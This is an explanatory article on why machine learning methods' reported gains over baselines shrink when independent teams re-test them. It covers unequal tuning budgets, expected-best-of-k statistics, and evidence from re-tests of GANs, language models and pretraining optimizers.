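# Inventor advantage in machine learning: why proposed methods' gains shrink when others re-test them

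## How a new method is tested, and what the inventor advantage is

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In many machine learning papers, a team describes a new method, compares it with existing ones and reports that the new one does better. When other people repeat the comparison, the new method's lead is often smaller, and sometimes it disappears. The inventor advantage is the lead reported in the inventor's own paper minus the lead found by people with no stake in either method. Here, "inventor" means the person or team that proposes a method and reports the first comparison of it with others.

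Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, observed that inventors themselves carry out many of the comparisons of classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories), so one might expect "substantial bias in favor of the new methods". Boulesteix and Eugster (2018), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, described twelve years of research on predicting patients' outcomes from gene-activity data, in which hundreds of authors had nearly all announced a method better than the existing ones, mostly based on a few example data sets. They took this as a sign that something was going wrong in the comparisons. But Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, noted that a field making steady progress would also produce a long run of papers in which the new method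 wins. Re-testing the methods is the only way to tell whether such a run reflects progress or biased comparisons.

### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a team has a new method, N, for training a program to recognise objects in photographs. To show that N is worth using, the team needs to compare it with an existing method for the same job, called the baseline (here, B). Both methods are tested on a shared task, called a benchmark. *The worst of both worlds*, by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, describes a benchmark as a data set of inputs and correct outputs together with a rule for scoring. In this example, the benchmark holds 60,000 photographs, each labelled with the object it shows, and the score is the percentage of objects a program names correctly.

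The team trains the program on 50,000 of the photographs. The program guesses a label, and a routine compares the guess with the correct label and shifts the program's internal numbers slightly to make the same error less likely. This happens many thousands of times. The experimenter must choose the settings that this process does not adjust, called hyperparameters. These include how large each shift is (the learning rate), how many times to go through the photographs, and how big the program should be. Hyperparameters matter a good deal. For example, if the learning rate is too high, the program's numbers never settle, and if it is too low, the program has barely learned anything when the computing time runs out.

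No formula gives the right values in advance, so the team trains the program from scratch with each of, say, 20 combinations and scores the results on another 5,000 photographs, the validation set. It keeps the combination that scores best. This search is called tuning, and the tuning budget is the number of combinations tried or the computing time used to try them.

The best of 20 validation scores is partly luck, because the team picked it for being the highest. The team therefore holds back the last 5,000 photographs, the test set, until the end, then scores the tuned program on them once and reports that score in the paper. It should then do the same for B, with the same photographs and an equally large tuning budget.

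Even with every hyperparameter fixed, a second run will usually give a slightly different score, because training starts from random internal numbers and takes the photographs in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, recount a well-known replication in reinforcement learning (programs that learn by trial and reward) in which details such as the seed changed the size of the apparent improvement. Careful teams therefore train with several seeds and report the average. The limited size of the test set adds further error. If a program is right 80 percent of the time, its score on a test of 5,000 photographs has a standard error of about 0.6 of a percentage point. A half-point lead from one run of each method is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

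### The advantage and its two parts

Write N_inv and B_inv for the scores that the inventor reports for the new method and the baseline, and N_ind and B_ind for the scores that independent people get. Higher is better. The inventor's claimed gain is N_inv − B_inv, the independent gain is N_ind − B_ind, and the advantage is the difference between the two:

advantage = (N_inv − B_inv) − (N_ind − B_ind)

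Putting the two scores of each method side by side gives the same quantity in another form:

advantage = (N_inv − N_ind) + (B_ind − B_inv)

The left bracket is the amount by which the inventor's score for the new method exceeds what others can get from it. The right bracket is the amount by which the inventor underrated the baseline. Some invented scores for the photograph task show how they add up:

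| Who ran the comparison | New method N | Baseline B | Lead of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor | 84 | 80 | 4 |
| Independents | 83 | 82 | 1 |

The inventor advantage is 3 points, three quarters of the claimed gain. One point comes from the paper's score for N being too high (84 − 83), and two come from its score for B being too low (82 − 80). An inventor advantage means that the paper overstated the new method's lead, but the method may still be better, as N is here by one point.

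The split matters because the two parts need different checks. Someone who doubts the paper and measures only N will get 83 against a reported 84, attribute the difference to the seed, and conclude that the paper was sound. They will have missed most of the problem, which is in the other column.

The advantage combines four scores, each with its own error. If those errors are independent and half a point each, the advantage has an error of one point, so a small value from a single re-test means little. The independent testers can also distort the advantage by handling a method badly. Mishandling N lowers N_ind and makes the advantage too large, while mishandling B lowers B_ind and makes the advantage too small or even negative.

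The two parts have a clear meaning only when the inventor and the independents use the same test. Suppose the independents use a harder set of photographs that lowers both methods' scores by 5 points, so that N scores 78 and B scores 77. The total is still 3, because the extra difficulty affects both methods equally. But the parts become 6 and −3, which makes it look as if the inventor had greatly inflated N's score and also inflated B's. If the new photographs suit B better than N, the total will also mix the inventor's treatment of the methods with a difference between data sets.

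### Three kinds of re-test

People often use "reproducing" a result to mean quite different things. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on the subject published since 2017 and sorted them into eight topics, because researchers had used the same few words for all of them. Understanding the inventor advantage requires distinguishing only three activities.

The simplest way to re-test a method is to re-run the inventor's code on the inventor's data. This catches missing files and numbers that can't be reproduced. But it keeps every choice in the original comparison, including any under-tuning of the baseline.

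A more laborious check is to re-implement the method by writing new code from the paper's description. If the new program does about as well as the old one, the method works as described and does not depend on a quirk of the original code. Raff and colleagues call re-implementation "highly understudied" and mention one attempt to re-implement 255 papers. Re-implementation mainly checks N_inv, and the baseline's score may still come straight from the original paper.

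The re-test that covers the whole formula repeats the comparison with a better-treated baseline, for example one given the same tuning budget as the new method. In the invented case, re-running the code gives 84 against 80, as published, and rewriting N from scratch might give 83.5. Most of the lead disappears only when somebody also spends 20 trials on B, which raises its score to 82. A result can therefore pass a re-run of the code and fail this re-test. Raff and colleagues likewise write that reproducibility "may be strictly achievable but meaningless" where the original setup contained an error.

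Who repeats the comparison also matters. Boulesteix and Eugster call a comparison neutral if its main purpose is to compare methods, its authors are reasonably neutral, and they choose methods, data and scoring on rational grounds. Someone who published a rival method six months earlier is less neutral than someone who has used several of the methods for years. Boulesteix and Eugster also don't think a reader can get a neutral comparison from an inventor's paper by ignoring the new method and comparing only the older ones. The inventor has no favourite among the older methods, but probably gave none of them much attention.

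### Why an advantage does not imply dishonesty

Nießl and colleagues ran an unusually direct test of how a method's results change between its original paper and a later one. They took two tasks from biostatistics and, for each, two papers that had introduced competing methods. Even four suitable papers were hard to find, because most inventors had not published working code for their comparisons. The team re-ran the inventors' code, then tested each method on its rival's study design, using the rival's data sets, competing methods and scoring. The re-runs did not match the published numbers exactly, but all four supported the original conclusions. Three of the four methods did worse on the rival's design.

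The main reason was the data. This surprised Nießl and colleagues in one of the two tasks, sorting cancer patients into biological subtypes, because both inventors had used the same public archive and the same types of measurement. But one had used 34 data sets and the other 10, and they had prepared them differently. For one type of lung cancer, the first version had 110 patients and the second 341. Both inventors also compared their methods with the same older one, but ran it with different settings (10 iterations versus 30). Each design looked well thought out, and Nießl and colleagues did not assume that any of the inventors had designed the test to favor their own method, though they could not rule it out.

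Four methods are too few to generalise from, but the experiment shows that part of a measured advantage can come from differences between test setups. Part can also come from what a method is designed to do. NEMO, one of the cancer methods, can handle patients with missing measurements. Its rival cannot, so the rival's test setup included no such patients and did not measure this strength of NEMO.

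Inventors can favour their own methods without being aware of it. Boulesteix and Eugster write that a researcher tends to accept a poor result from a competing method, even when a programming error caused it, but would search at length for the error if the new method gave the same result. Selective publication can also produce an advantage, even if no researcher favours any method. They imagine ten teams that have the same idea for a method that does not work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. One gets a good result by chance and another adjusts the method until it wins, so the only two published papers report success. Evidence from whole literatures is needed to determine how much of the advantage comes from the inventor's interest in the new method's success and how much from knowing that method better.

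### The allegiance effect in psychotherapy

Psychotherapy researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. They call it the allegiance effect, meaning that a treatment does better in studies run by its supporters. *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues, 1999) reviewed 29 studies that compared treatments, and rated each researcher's allegiance from the published report, colleagues' judgements and the researcher's own account. Together the three ratings explained 69 percent of the variance in outcomes, an unusually high figure from a small set of studies. Later estimates are much lower. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) pooled 30 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) and found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and outcome, or about 7 percent of the variance.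 The correlation also varied with the meta-analysts' own allegiance to the idea that allegiance causes bias. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) examined 240 trials. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large where a researcher had an allegiance to it. It was 2.39 times as large where the researcher had developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists, but the margin of error was wide (1.15 to 4.99). The study found no significant effect for cognitive behavioural therapy.

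A correlation of this kind could arise innocently, because researchers come to favour the treatments that work. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues tested this explanation in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (2012), using 29 comparisons between trauma therapies that are about equally effective. If it were the whole explanation, allegiance would have explained none of the variance there, but it explained 12 percent. In *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?* (2024), Zimmerman and Marcus matched 19 pairs of studies that had compared the same two therapies for the same disorder, but whose authors had opposite preferences. The conclusions fitted an allegiance bias in 10 pairs. In *Allegiance Association or Bias?* (2021), the dissertation behind that work, Zimmerman judged that real differences between the therapies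 best explained a minority of the pairs. The bias is therefore probably real but far from universal.

Psychotherapy trials resemble machine learning comparisons in that the people who run them hope for a particular result and may take less care over the treatment they do not favour. Some also have weak baselines. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* reports that humanistic therapies often enter trials as the comparison treatment, in versions that fall short of proper therapy, but the meta-analysis found no clear evidence that this changed the outcomes.

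The analogy with psychotherapy is limited because an outsider can repeat a machine learning experiment more exactly than a therapy trial. A therapist is part of the treatment, knows which treatment she is giving, and may believe in it. According to *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders*, the protocol for a clinical trial, differences between therapists have larger effects than differences between treatments. A sceptical clinic cannot reproduce the inventor's therapist when it re-tests a treatment. But if the inventor of a machine learning method releases the code and data, an outsider can run N exactly as published, change only the effort that goes into B, and see how much of the lead remains.

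## Searching longer for good settings: evidence from GANs

An outsider repeating a comparison can first check whether both methods had the same tuning budget. If an inventor tries 100 hyperparameter combinations for the new method and only 10 for the baseline, the new method will usually score higher, even when the two are equally good. We can calculate the size of this lead with basic statistics.

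### The expected best of k tries

Suppose the new method N and the baseline B are really the same program under two names. Each try uses a random combination of hyperparameters, and the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of k tries is below some value x only if all k of them are. So if one try has probability F(x) of falling below x, the best of k independent tries has probability F(x)^k. From this, Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, derived the expected best score:

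expected best of k = μ + c_k × σ

The multiplier c_k depends only on the number of tries. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, lists the expected distance between the highest and lowest of k normal scores. This is twice c_k, because the bell curve is symmetric, so halving the listed values gives the multipliers:

| Number of tries, k | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
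| c_k | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

A method with 100 tries therefore beats an identical method with 10 tries by 0.97 standard deviations on average. If the mean score is 78 and the standard deviation is 2 points, B gets 81.1 and N gets 83.0. The inventor reports a gain of 1.9 points that is entirely inventor advantage.

The budget that the independent testers choose determines which method's score appears to be wrong. If they give each method 100 tries, B rises to 83.0, and the inventor seems to have underrated the baseline. If they give each method 10, N falls to 81.1, and the inventor seems to have overrated the new method. The total error is 1.9 in both cases.

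Early tries raise the expected best score much more than late ones. Ten tries against two also produce a lead of about 0.97 standard deviations, so an inventor can create a misleading gain without much computing. A longer search can also make the worse method look better. If B is better by half a standard deviation, N with 100 tries will still beat B with 10 by almost half a standard deviation on average.

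Real scores are not exactly normally distributed, and many have a ceiling. Bajgar and colleagues trained a reading-comprehension program, the AS Reader, 197 times with random hyperparameters. The expected accuracy of the best run was 61.3 percent with one try, 63.3 percent with five and 63.5 percent with twenty. The gain from five tries to twenty was 10 percent of the gain from one to five, compared with about 60 percent for a normal distribution. The formula can therefore overstate how much a very long search adds, although the first few tries mattered as much as it predicts.

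### Good settings and lucky seeds

A search can find better hyperparameters or just a lucky random seed. Better hyperparameters improve the program, and the improvement should carry over to new data, but the inventor is wrong to credit the method with it because it came from the search. A lucky seed may produce a high validation score without any improvement on the test set.

Bajgar and colleagues extended their formula to the case where a researcher chooses a run by its validation score and reports its test score. The expected gain is ρ × c_k × σ, where σ is now the standard deviation of the test scores and ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores. When only the seed varied, they estimated a rank correlation of 0.18 for the AS Reader and 0.10 for ResNet, an image classifier. When the AS Reader's hyperparameters varied too, the correlation was 0.83. Using these values as rough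 estimates of ρ, choosing the best of ten seeds raises the expected test score by less than 0.3 standard deviations, while choosing the best of ten settings raises it by about 1.3. If the researcher chooses by test score instead, the expected reported score rises by the full 1.54 standard deviations, even if the runs differ only by luck.

Changing only the random seed can change a score by as much as many published improvements. With fixed hyperparameters, the middle half of 74 ResNet runs spanned 0.98 percentage points of accuracy, and the middle half of 370 AS Reader runs spanned 1.20. The median gaps between successive published results on the same two data sets were 0.86 and 1.15 points. Papers seldom gave readers a way to account for this variation. Bajgar and colleagues found that none of the more than ten papers they examined with results on the AS Reader's data set used a statistical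 test or a confidence interval. Most gave only the best run's score, without the number of runs.

### Curves of score against budget

Giving both methods the same budget removes the lead calculated above, but the winner can still depend on the size of that budget. Suppose a steady method's scores have mean 78 and standard deviation 1, and an erratic method's scores have mean 76 and standard deviation 2. With one try each, the steady method leads by 2 points. The two draw level when c_k reaches 2, which happens at 28 tries according to a University of Washington table. With 100 tries each, the erratic method leads by half a point.

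Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, found a crossing of this kind with real programs. They tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a convolutional neural network, using both to sort film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected validation accuracy with fewer than 10 tries, and the neural network did with more. After all 50 tries, the best scores were 39.8 percent for logistic regression and 40.5 percent for the neural network. A paper that reported only those scores would have favored the neural network, even though logistic regression was the better choice for anyone who could make only five tries.

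Dodge and colleagues therefore recommended publishing the whole curve of expected best score against number of tries. This requires no extra training, because a researcher who has made m random tries can estimate the expected best of any smaller number k from them. Sort the m scores from lowest to highest, x_1 to x_m. The estimate is a weighted average in which each score's weight is the chance that it would be the highest of k scores drawn from the list:

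estimated best of k = sum over i of x_i × [(i/m)^k − ((i−1)/m)^k]

For example, suppose four runs scored 70, 76, 78 and 80, and a reader wants the expected best score from two runs. The scores get weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the estimate is 78.0.

The formula allows the same run to be drawn twice, which leaves only one score to choose from in that pair. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this makes the estimate too low on average. Their alternative averages over sets of different runs. In the example, this gives six pairs and raises the estimate to 78.7. In one of their simulations, with 25 tries per method, the original estimate ranked the worse of two document classifiers higher at budgets of 20 to 25 tries.

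Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted the proof but still recommended their original formula. The unbiased version varies more from one set of runs to the next. They made 100 real tries for each of two text classifiers and repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 tries. The unbiased formula more often picked the classifier that was worse overall. With 100 tries per method, the formulas give nearly the same curve, so the choice between them matters mainly for small searches.

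Tang and colleagues also make a criticism that matters more in practice. Researchers often put error bands on these curves by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the same runs, and these bands make the curves look more certain than they are. In simulations with 50 runs, bands meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time contained it only about 70 percent of the time at a budget of 20. The curves also can't show what would happen with more tries than the researcher made.

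*Show Your Work* used curves of expected best score against number of tries to estimate how much searching went into published scores on SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The team that created SciTail had also proposed a new method, DGEM, and reported that it beat three others. In the re-test, DGEM needed about 20 tries for its expected best score to match its published one, while a simple word-overlap baseline needed 2. All the methods rose well above their published scores with a large budget, and the order at the top changed with the budget. These results fit a long search for the new method and a short one for the baseline, but the evidence is indirect. The SciTail paper did not describe its search, so the re-testers had to choose the hyperparameter ranges themselves, and they suspected that the original team had tuned by hand.

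Few papers of the time gave enough information for a reader to do better. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 74 percent reported at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10 percent reported how many tries it took to find them.

### GANs and how to score them

The best-known test of tuning budgets concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading programs for generating images in the late 2010s, before diffusion models largely replaced them. A GAN consists of two programs trained together. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. This process is unstable and sometimes produces a generator that makes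 only a few kinds of image.

A generated image has no correct label, so there is no accuracy to report. Researchers commonly use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) instead. They pass a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an existing image-recognition network and record the values in one of its inner layers. Each set then has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the values spread and vary together. The score is the distance between the two:

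FID = |μ_real − μ_gen|² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. FID gets worse if the images look wrong or lack variety, but it cannot detect copying, so a program that merely stored its training images would get an excellent score.

### Seven GANs with equal budgets

By 2017 researchers had proposed many variants of the GAN, each with evidence that it improved on earlier ones. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven of them and a variational autoencoder (VAE), an image generator that trains without a discriminator. The GANs differed mainly in their loss, the formula that measures how badly the generator and discriminator are doing during training. NS GAN was the natural baseline because it used a loss from the original 2014 GAN paper.

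The team used four standard data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces (CelebA). All the GANs had the same network architecture, except that BEGAN required a different type of discriminator. The team chose an architecture that none of the variants had been designed for. They then tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each model on each data set, or 3,200 training runs in all. The learning rate could take any value from 0.00001 to 0.01. Finally, they re-trained each model on each data set with the best setting found, using 50 random seeds. Repeating the experiments would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor of the time.

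To draw the budget curves, Lucic and colleagues resampled the 100 scores 5,000 times for each budget and recorded the lowest FID each time. The average lowest FID falls as the budget grows, for the same reason that the expected best of k rises with k. The team concluded that a "bad" algorithm with a large budget could therefore beat a "good" one with a small budget, and that reporting only the lowest FID is meaningless.

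With its inventors' recommended settings, the variant WGAN had an FID of 154.5 on CIFAR-10 and 97.9 on CelebA. After the search, its average FIDs were 55.2 and 41.3. The 99-point improvement on CIFAR-10 is several times as large as most of the differences between GANs on that data set. Part of the improvement arose because the inventors had chosen their settings for other architectures, but a researcher who kept those settings when using WGAN as a baseline in a new architecture would have underestimated it for the same reason.

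### Whether the methods reached similar scores

The paper's abstract claims that most models "can reach similar scores with enough hyperparameter optimization and random restarts". The results of the 50 re-runs support this only in part. The table gives the average FID and its standard deviation across seeds, after Lucic and colleagues had removed outlying runs:

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
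|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM GAN | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| NS GAN | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |
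| VAE | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the leading methods, WGAN, WGAN GP and NS GAN, score within 3.3 points of each other. But on CelebA, WGAN GP scores 30.0 and NS GAN 55.0, a difference far too large to come from the random seeds. Both had 100 tries, which is where the budget curves end, so the study doesn't show whether 1,000 tries would close the gap.

The evidence better supports the claim that no method wins on every dataset. Judged by FID, WGAN GP is the best model on faces by almost 9 points but the worst GAN on handwritten digits, where its score is about three times WGAN's. An inventor who tested it only on faces and one who tested it only on digits could both report accurate results and reach opposite conclusions.

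Lucic and colleagues also reported no evidence that any algorithm consistently beats NS GAN. Their averages support this less clearly, because WGAN has a lower FID than NS GAN on all four data sets. The lead is only 0.1 points on MNIST, well within the variation between seeds, but it is 5.0 on Fashion-MNIST, 3.3 on CIFAR-10 and 13.7 on CelebA. With 50 seeds per method, even 3.3 points is too much for seed variation to explain. However, the seeds measure only the variation around the one setting chosen for each method. Each setting came from a single search of 100 tries, and a second search might have found a better one for either method. Luck in the search could plausibly explain the lead on CIFAR-10, but it is less likely to explain the lead on CelebA.

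WGAN's lead also depended on searching again for each data set. In a second experiment, the team used the results on Fashion-MNIST to choose narrower ranges of hyperparameters, then tried 50 settings from those ranges on every data set. On the other data sets, the ranges worked well for NS GAN and less well for WGAN. Someone who can't run a full search for every new data set may therefore have a good reason to use NS GAN, the older method.

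The paper is also inconsistent about when the models become similar. The caption to the budget curves says all models reach a similar lowest FID with a relatively low budget, while the abstract and conclusion say the differences shrink with a high one. With a small budget, results depend so much on luck in the search that a real difference is hard to detect. With a large budget, the models would look similar only if the methods themselves performed about equally well, and on CelebA they did not.

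Some features of the design could have changed the ranking. During each training run, the team calculated FID against 10,000 test images every five passes through the data and kept the best value, which broke the usual rule against choosing on the test set. They did this for every model, but a model whose score fluctuates during training gains more from it. A fixed number of random tries also favours methods with few hyperparameters, because there are fewer combinations to cover. Lucic and colleagues considered this fair, since practitioners face the same problem. Using a single architecture and small images might also have missed differences that appear in larger networks. The team wrote that they could not rule out that some models do much better under conditions they had not explored.

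The results also depended on the scoring rule. The team built an artificial data set of triangles so they could measure directly whether the generated shapes were correct and whether they covered the full range of possible triangles. NS GAN and WGAN did well on a score that combined the two measures. BEGAN, which had the second-best FID on faces, did poorly.

The study measured how much tuning can change a ranking. It did not repeat the inventors' own comparisons, so it did not calculate an inventor advantage for each variant. It shows that unequal tuning budgets could have produced many of the gains claimed in the GAN literature, but not how many they did produce.

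### Later comparisons of GANs

Two teams soon ran similar tests on other kinds of data. O'Brien, Groh and Dubey (2018), in *Evaluating Generative Adversarial Networks on Explicitly Parameterized Distributions*, trained 16 variants, including the same seven, on numbers drawn from known probability distributions, so they could compare each variant's output with the true distribution. No variant was best on every measure for any data set, and the order changed with the measure. They warned against ranking the variants at all, because the differences could be marginal. But their networks were tiny, so the result is weak evidence about differences that appear only in large image generators.

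Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, applied the same approach to GANs that write sentences, comparing them with an ordinary language model, which learns to predict the next word. They tried 100 random settings for each model, then re-trained the best one seven times and reported the average, because the best score in a search usually came from a lucky seed. No GAN did convincingly better than the language model, and adversarial training consistently made the results worse in the searches. The GANs' inventors could reasonably object that the team tested simplified versions of their methods. The test of LeakGAN, for example, left out the original's complicated reinforcement learning procedure, so it could not show whether that procedure had contributed to the published gain.

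## Tuning the new method more than the old: evidence from language models

Researchers have also proposed many improvements to the ordinary language models that competed well with GANs. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, re-tested two newer designs against a much older one. The newer designs had better published scores, but when the team tuned all three with the same automatic method, the old design scored best on two of three collections of text and tied for best on the third.

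### Perplexity and the three designs

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. To test it, researchers take a text it has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each word that actually came next. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one score:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/60 has a perplexity of 60, the same as a model choosing among 60 equally likely words.

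The old design was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), from 1997. It reads a text one word at a time and carries a list of numbers forward as its memory. Gates control how much of the memory it keeps and how much new information it adds. The Recurrent Highway Network (RHN), from 2016, updates its memory in several steps for each word. The NAS cell, from the same year, came from an automated search through thousands of candidate designs.

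Melis and colleagues compared designs with equal numbers of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. On both word-level collections, Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2, they tested designs with 10 million and 24 million parameters. An automatic tuner used the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. It set the learning rate, the share of parameters used to represent words, and several kinds of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it memorises less. For a four-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters, the tuner ran about 1,500 trials. An inventor without a computing cluster could hardly have done the same for every baseline.

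### The advantage on Penn Treebank

The table gives each design's perplexity on Penn Treebank before and after the re-test, using published models of roughly the same size:

| | LSTM | RHN | NAS cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 65.4 (24 million) | 64.0 (25 million) |
| Retuned, 24 million parameters | 58.3 | 62.2 | 59.7 |
| Improvement | 10.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Because lower is better, the RHN's gain is the LSTM's perplexity minus its own. The published scores give it a claimed gain of 69.0 − 65.4 = 3.6 points. The re-test gives an independent gain of 58.3 − 62.2 = −3.9, so the RHN went from winning to losing by about the same distance. The inventor advantage is 3.6 − (−3.9) = 7.5 points, and it splits into two parts as before:

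advantage = (62.2 − 65.4) + (69.0 − 58.3) = −3.2 + 10.7 = 7.5

The part for the new method is negative because the independent team got a better score from the RHN than its inventors did. The LSTM's published score therefore accounts for more than the whole advantage. The published RHN and LSTM scores came from different papers, so the 3.6 points are strictly a lead between two publications.

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new random seeds and found that the scores varied by about 0.4 points on Penn Treebank. After also allowing for the limited size of the test set, they considered a gap of 1.0 points statistically robust.

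### Why the old design improved more

Melis and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it more extensively, and called this "nearly unavoidable during model development". An inventor who works on a design for months runs it many times, notices what fails and adjusts the settings. The baseline gets few such runs, or none if the inventor copies its score from an older paper. By the time of publication, the new method has less to gain from further tuning than the baseline does.

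The NAS cell fits this account less well. Melis and colleagues wrote that it benefited only a little from their tuning, because its inventors had already run a systematic search. But at the same size it improved by 4.3 points, more than the RHN but much less than the LSTM.

The re-test changed the models' architectures as well as their tuning. The retuned LSTM had four layers instead of the published version's two, plus extra connections that carried each layer's output straight to the end. The RHN took five processing steps per word instead of its inventors' ten. The team also tried three depths of LSTM but only one depth of each other model, which gave the LSTM two extra chances to score well. This hardly affects the comparison with the RHN, since even the worst LSTM with 24 million parameters scored 59.6. It matters more for the NAS cell, because the one-layer versions of the NAS cell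 and the LSTM were effectively equal, at 59.7 and 59.5.

A result on Wikitext-2 comes closer to isolating the effect of the settings. A one-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters had a perplexity of 76.3 with the settings the tuner had chosen for Penn Treebank, a similar data set. Running the tuner again on Wikitext-2 lowered the perplexity by 10.4 points, to 65.9. Earlier papers had commonly reused Penn Treebank settings on Wikitext-2.

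Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs. However, they report that Merity and colleagues, working in parallel, reached a perplexity of 57.3 on Penn Treebank with another LSTM, so the LSTM's improvement did not depend on one team's setup.

The third collection, Enwik8, shows how a re-test can underrate a new method. Its scores are in bits per character, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to each character that occurred. Again, lower is better. With 46 million parameters, the LSTM and the RHN both scored 1.30, while the RHN's inventors had reported 1.27. Melis and colleagues had trained for only 14 passes through the data, about a tenth as long as the inventors had. Their RHN was probably undertrained, so its score of 1.30 is weak evidence against the published 1.27.

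### Faster optimizers for training language models

Today's language models use a different architecture, the Transformer, and training one from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so a better optimizer is valuable. An optimizer is the rule for how far to shift each parameter after each batch of text. The standard one, AdamW, sets each parameter's step size from the history of that parameter's own gradients (how much the error changes as the parameter changes). Newer optimizers such as Muon and Soap treat each matrix of parameters as a unit. Inventors of new optimizers have commonly claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

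*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It measures speed-up by how much text each optimizer needs to reach a given loss (the logarithm of perplexity). If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and a rival needs 10 billion, the rival's speed-up is 1.4.

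The team tuned every optimizer separately. Starting from settings close to those in the inventor's paper, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change did. They ran this full search for six combinations of model size and amount of text. For six more combinations, they searched only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale. At 1.2 billion parameters, a full search for every optimizer would have taken too much compute, so they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller models.

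Much of the earlier work used a badly tuned AdamW baseline. Several papers took their settings from GPT-3, a 2020 language model, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. An inventor who tuned a new optimizer well but kept the old settings for AdamW could therefore have reported a twofold speed-up even if the two optimizers were equally good.

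No optimizer achieved a speed-up of more than about 1.4 over the tuned AdamW. Muon and Soap reached roughly 1.3 to 1.4 on the smallest models, but only 1.1 on models with 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, with 193 billion tokens of training text, Muon no longer produced a better model than AdamW, averaging 67.0 percent on ten standard tests to AdamW's 67.2. A speed-up of 2 saves half the training text, 1.4 saves 29 percent, and 1.1 saves 9 percent.

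The inventors of Soap ran a separate search for their AdamW baseline. They claimed a 1.4× speed-up, which Wen and colleagues singled out as the claim closest to what they measured. The tuning explanation predicts this result, but one optimizer is weak evidence for a rule.

The team behind Sophia searched for the best learning rate for the baseline, AdamW, but still got a misleading result because their software did not fully shuffle the training text. This made AdamW's best rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With properly shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia on models below half a billion parameters.

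Giving both optimizers the same settings can also make a comparison unfair. Weight decay, which pulls parameters back towards zero during training, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer with a similar update rule, so a shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

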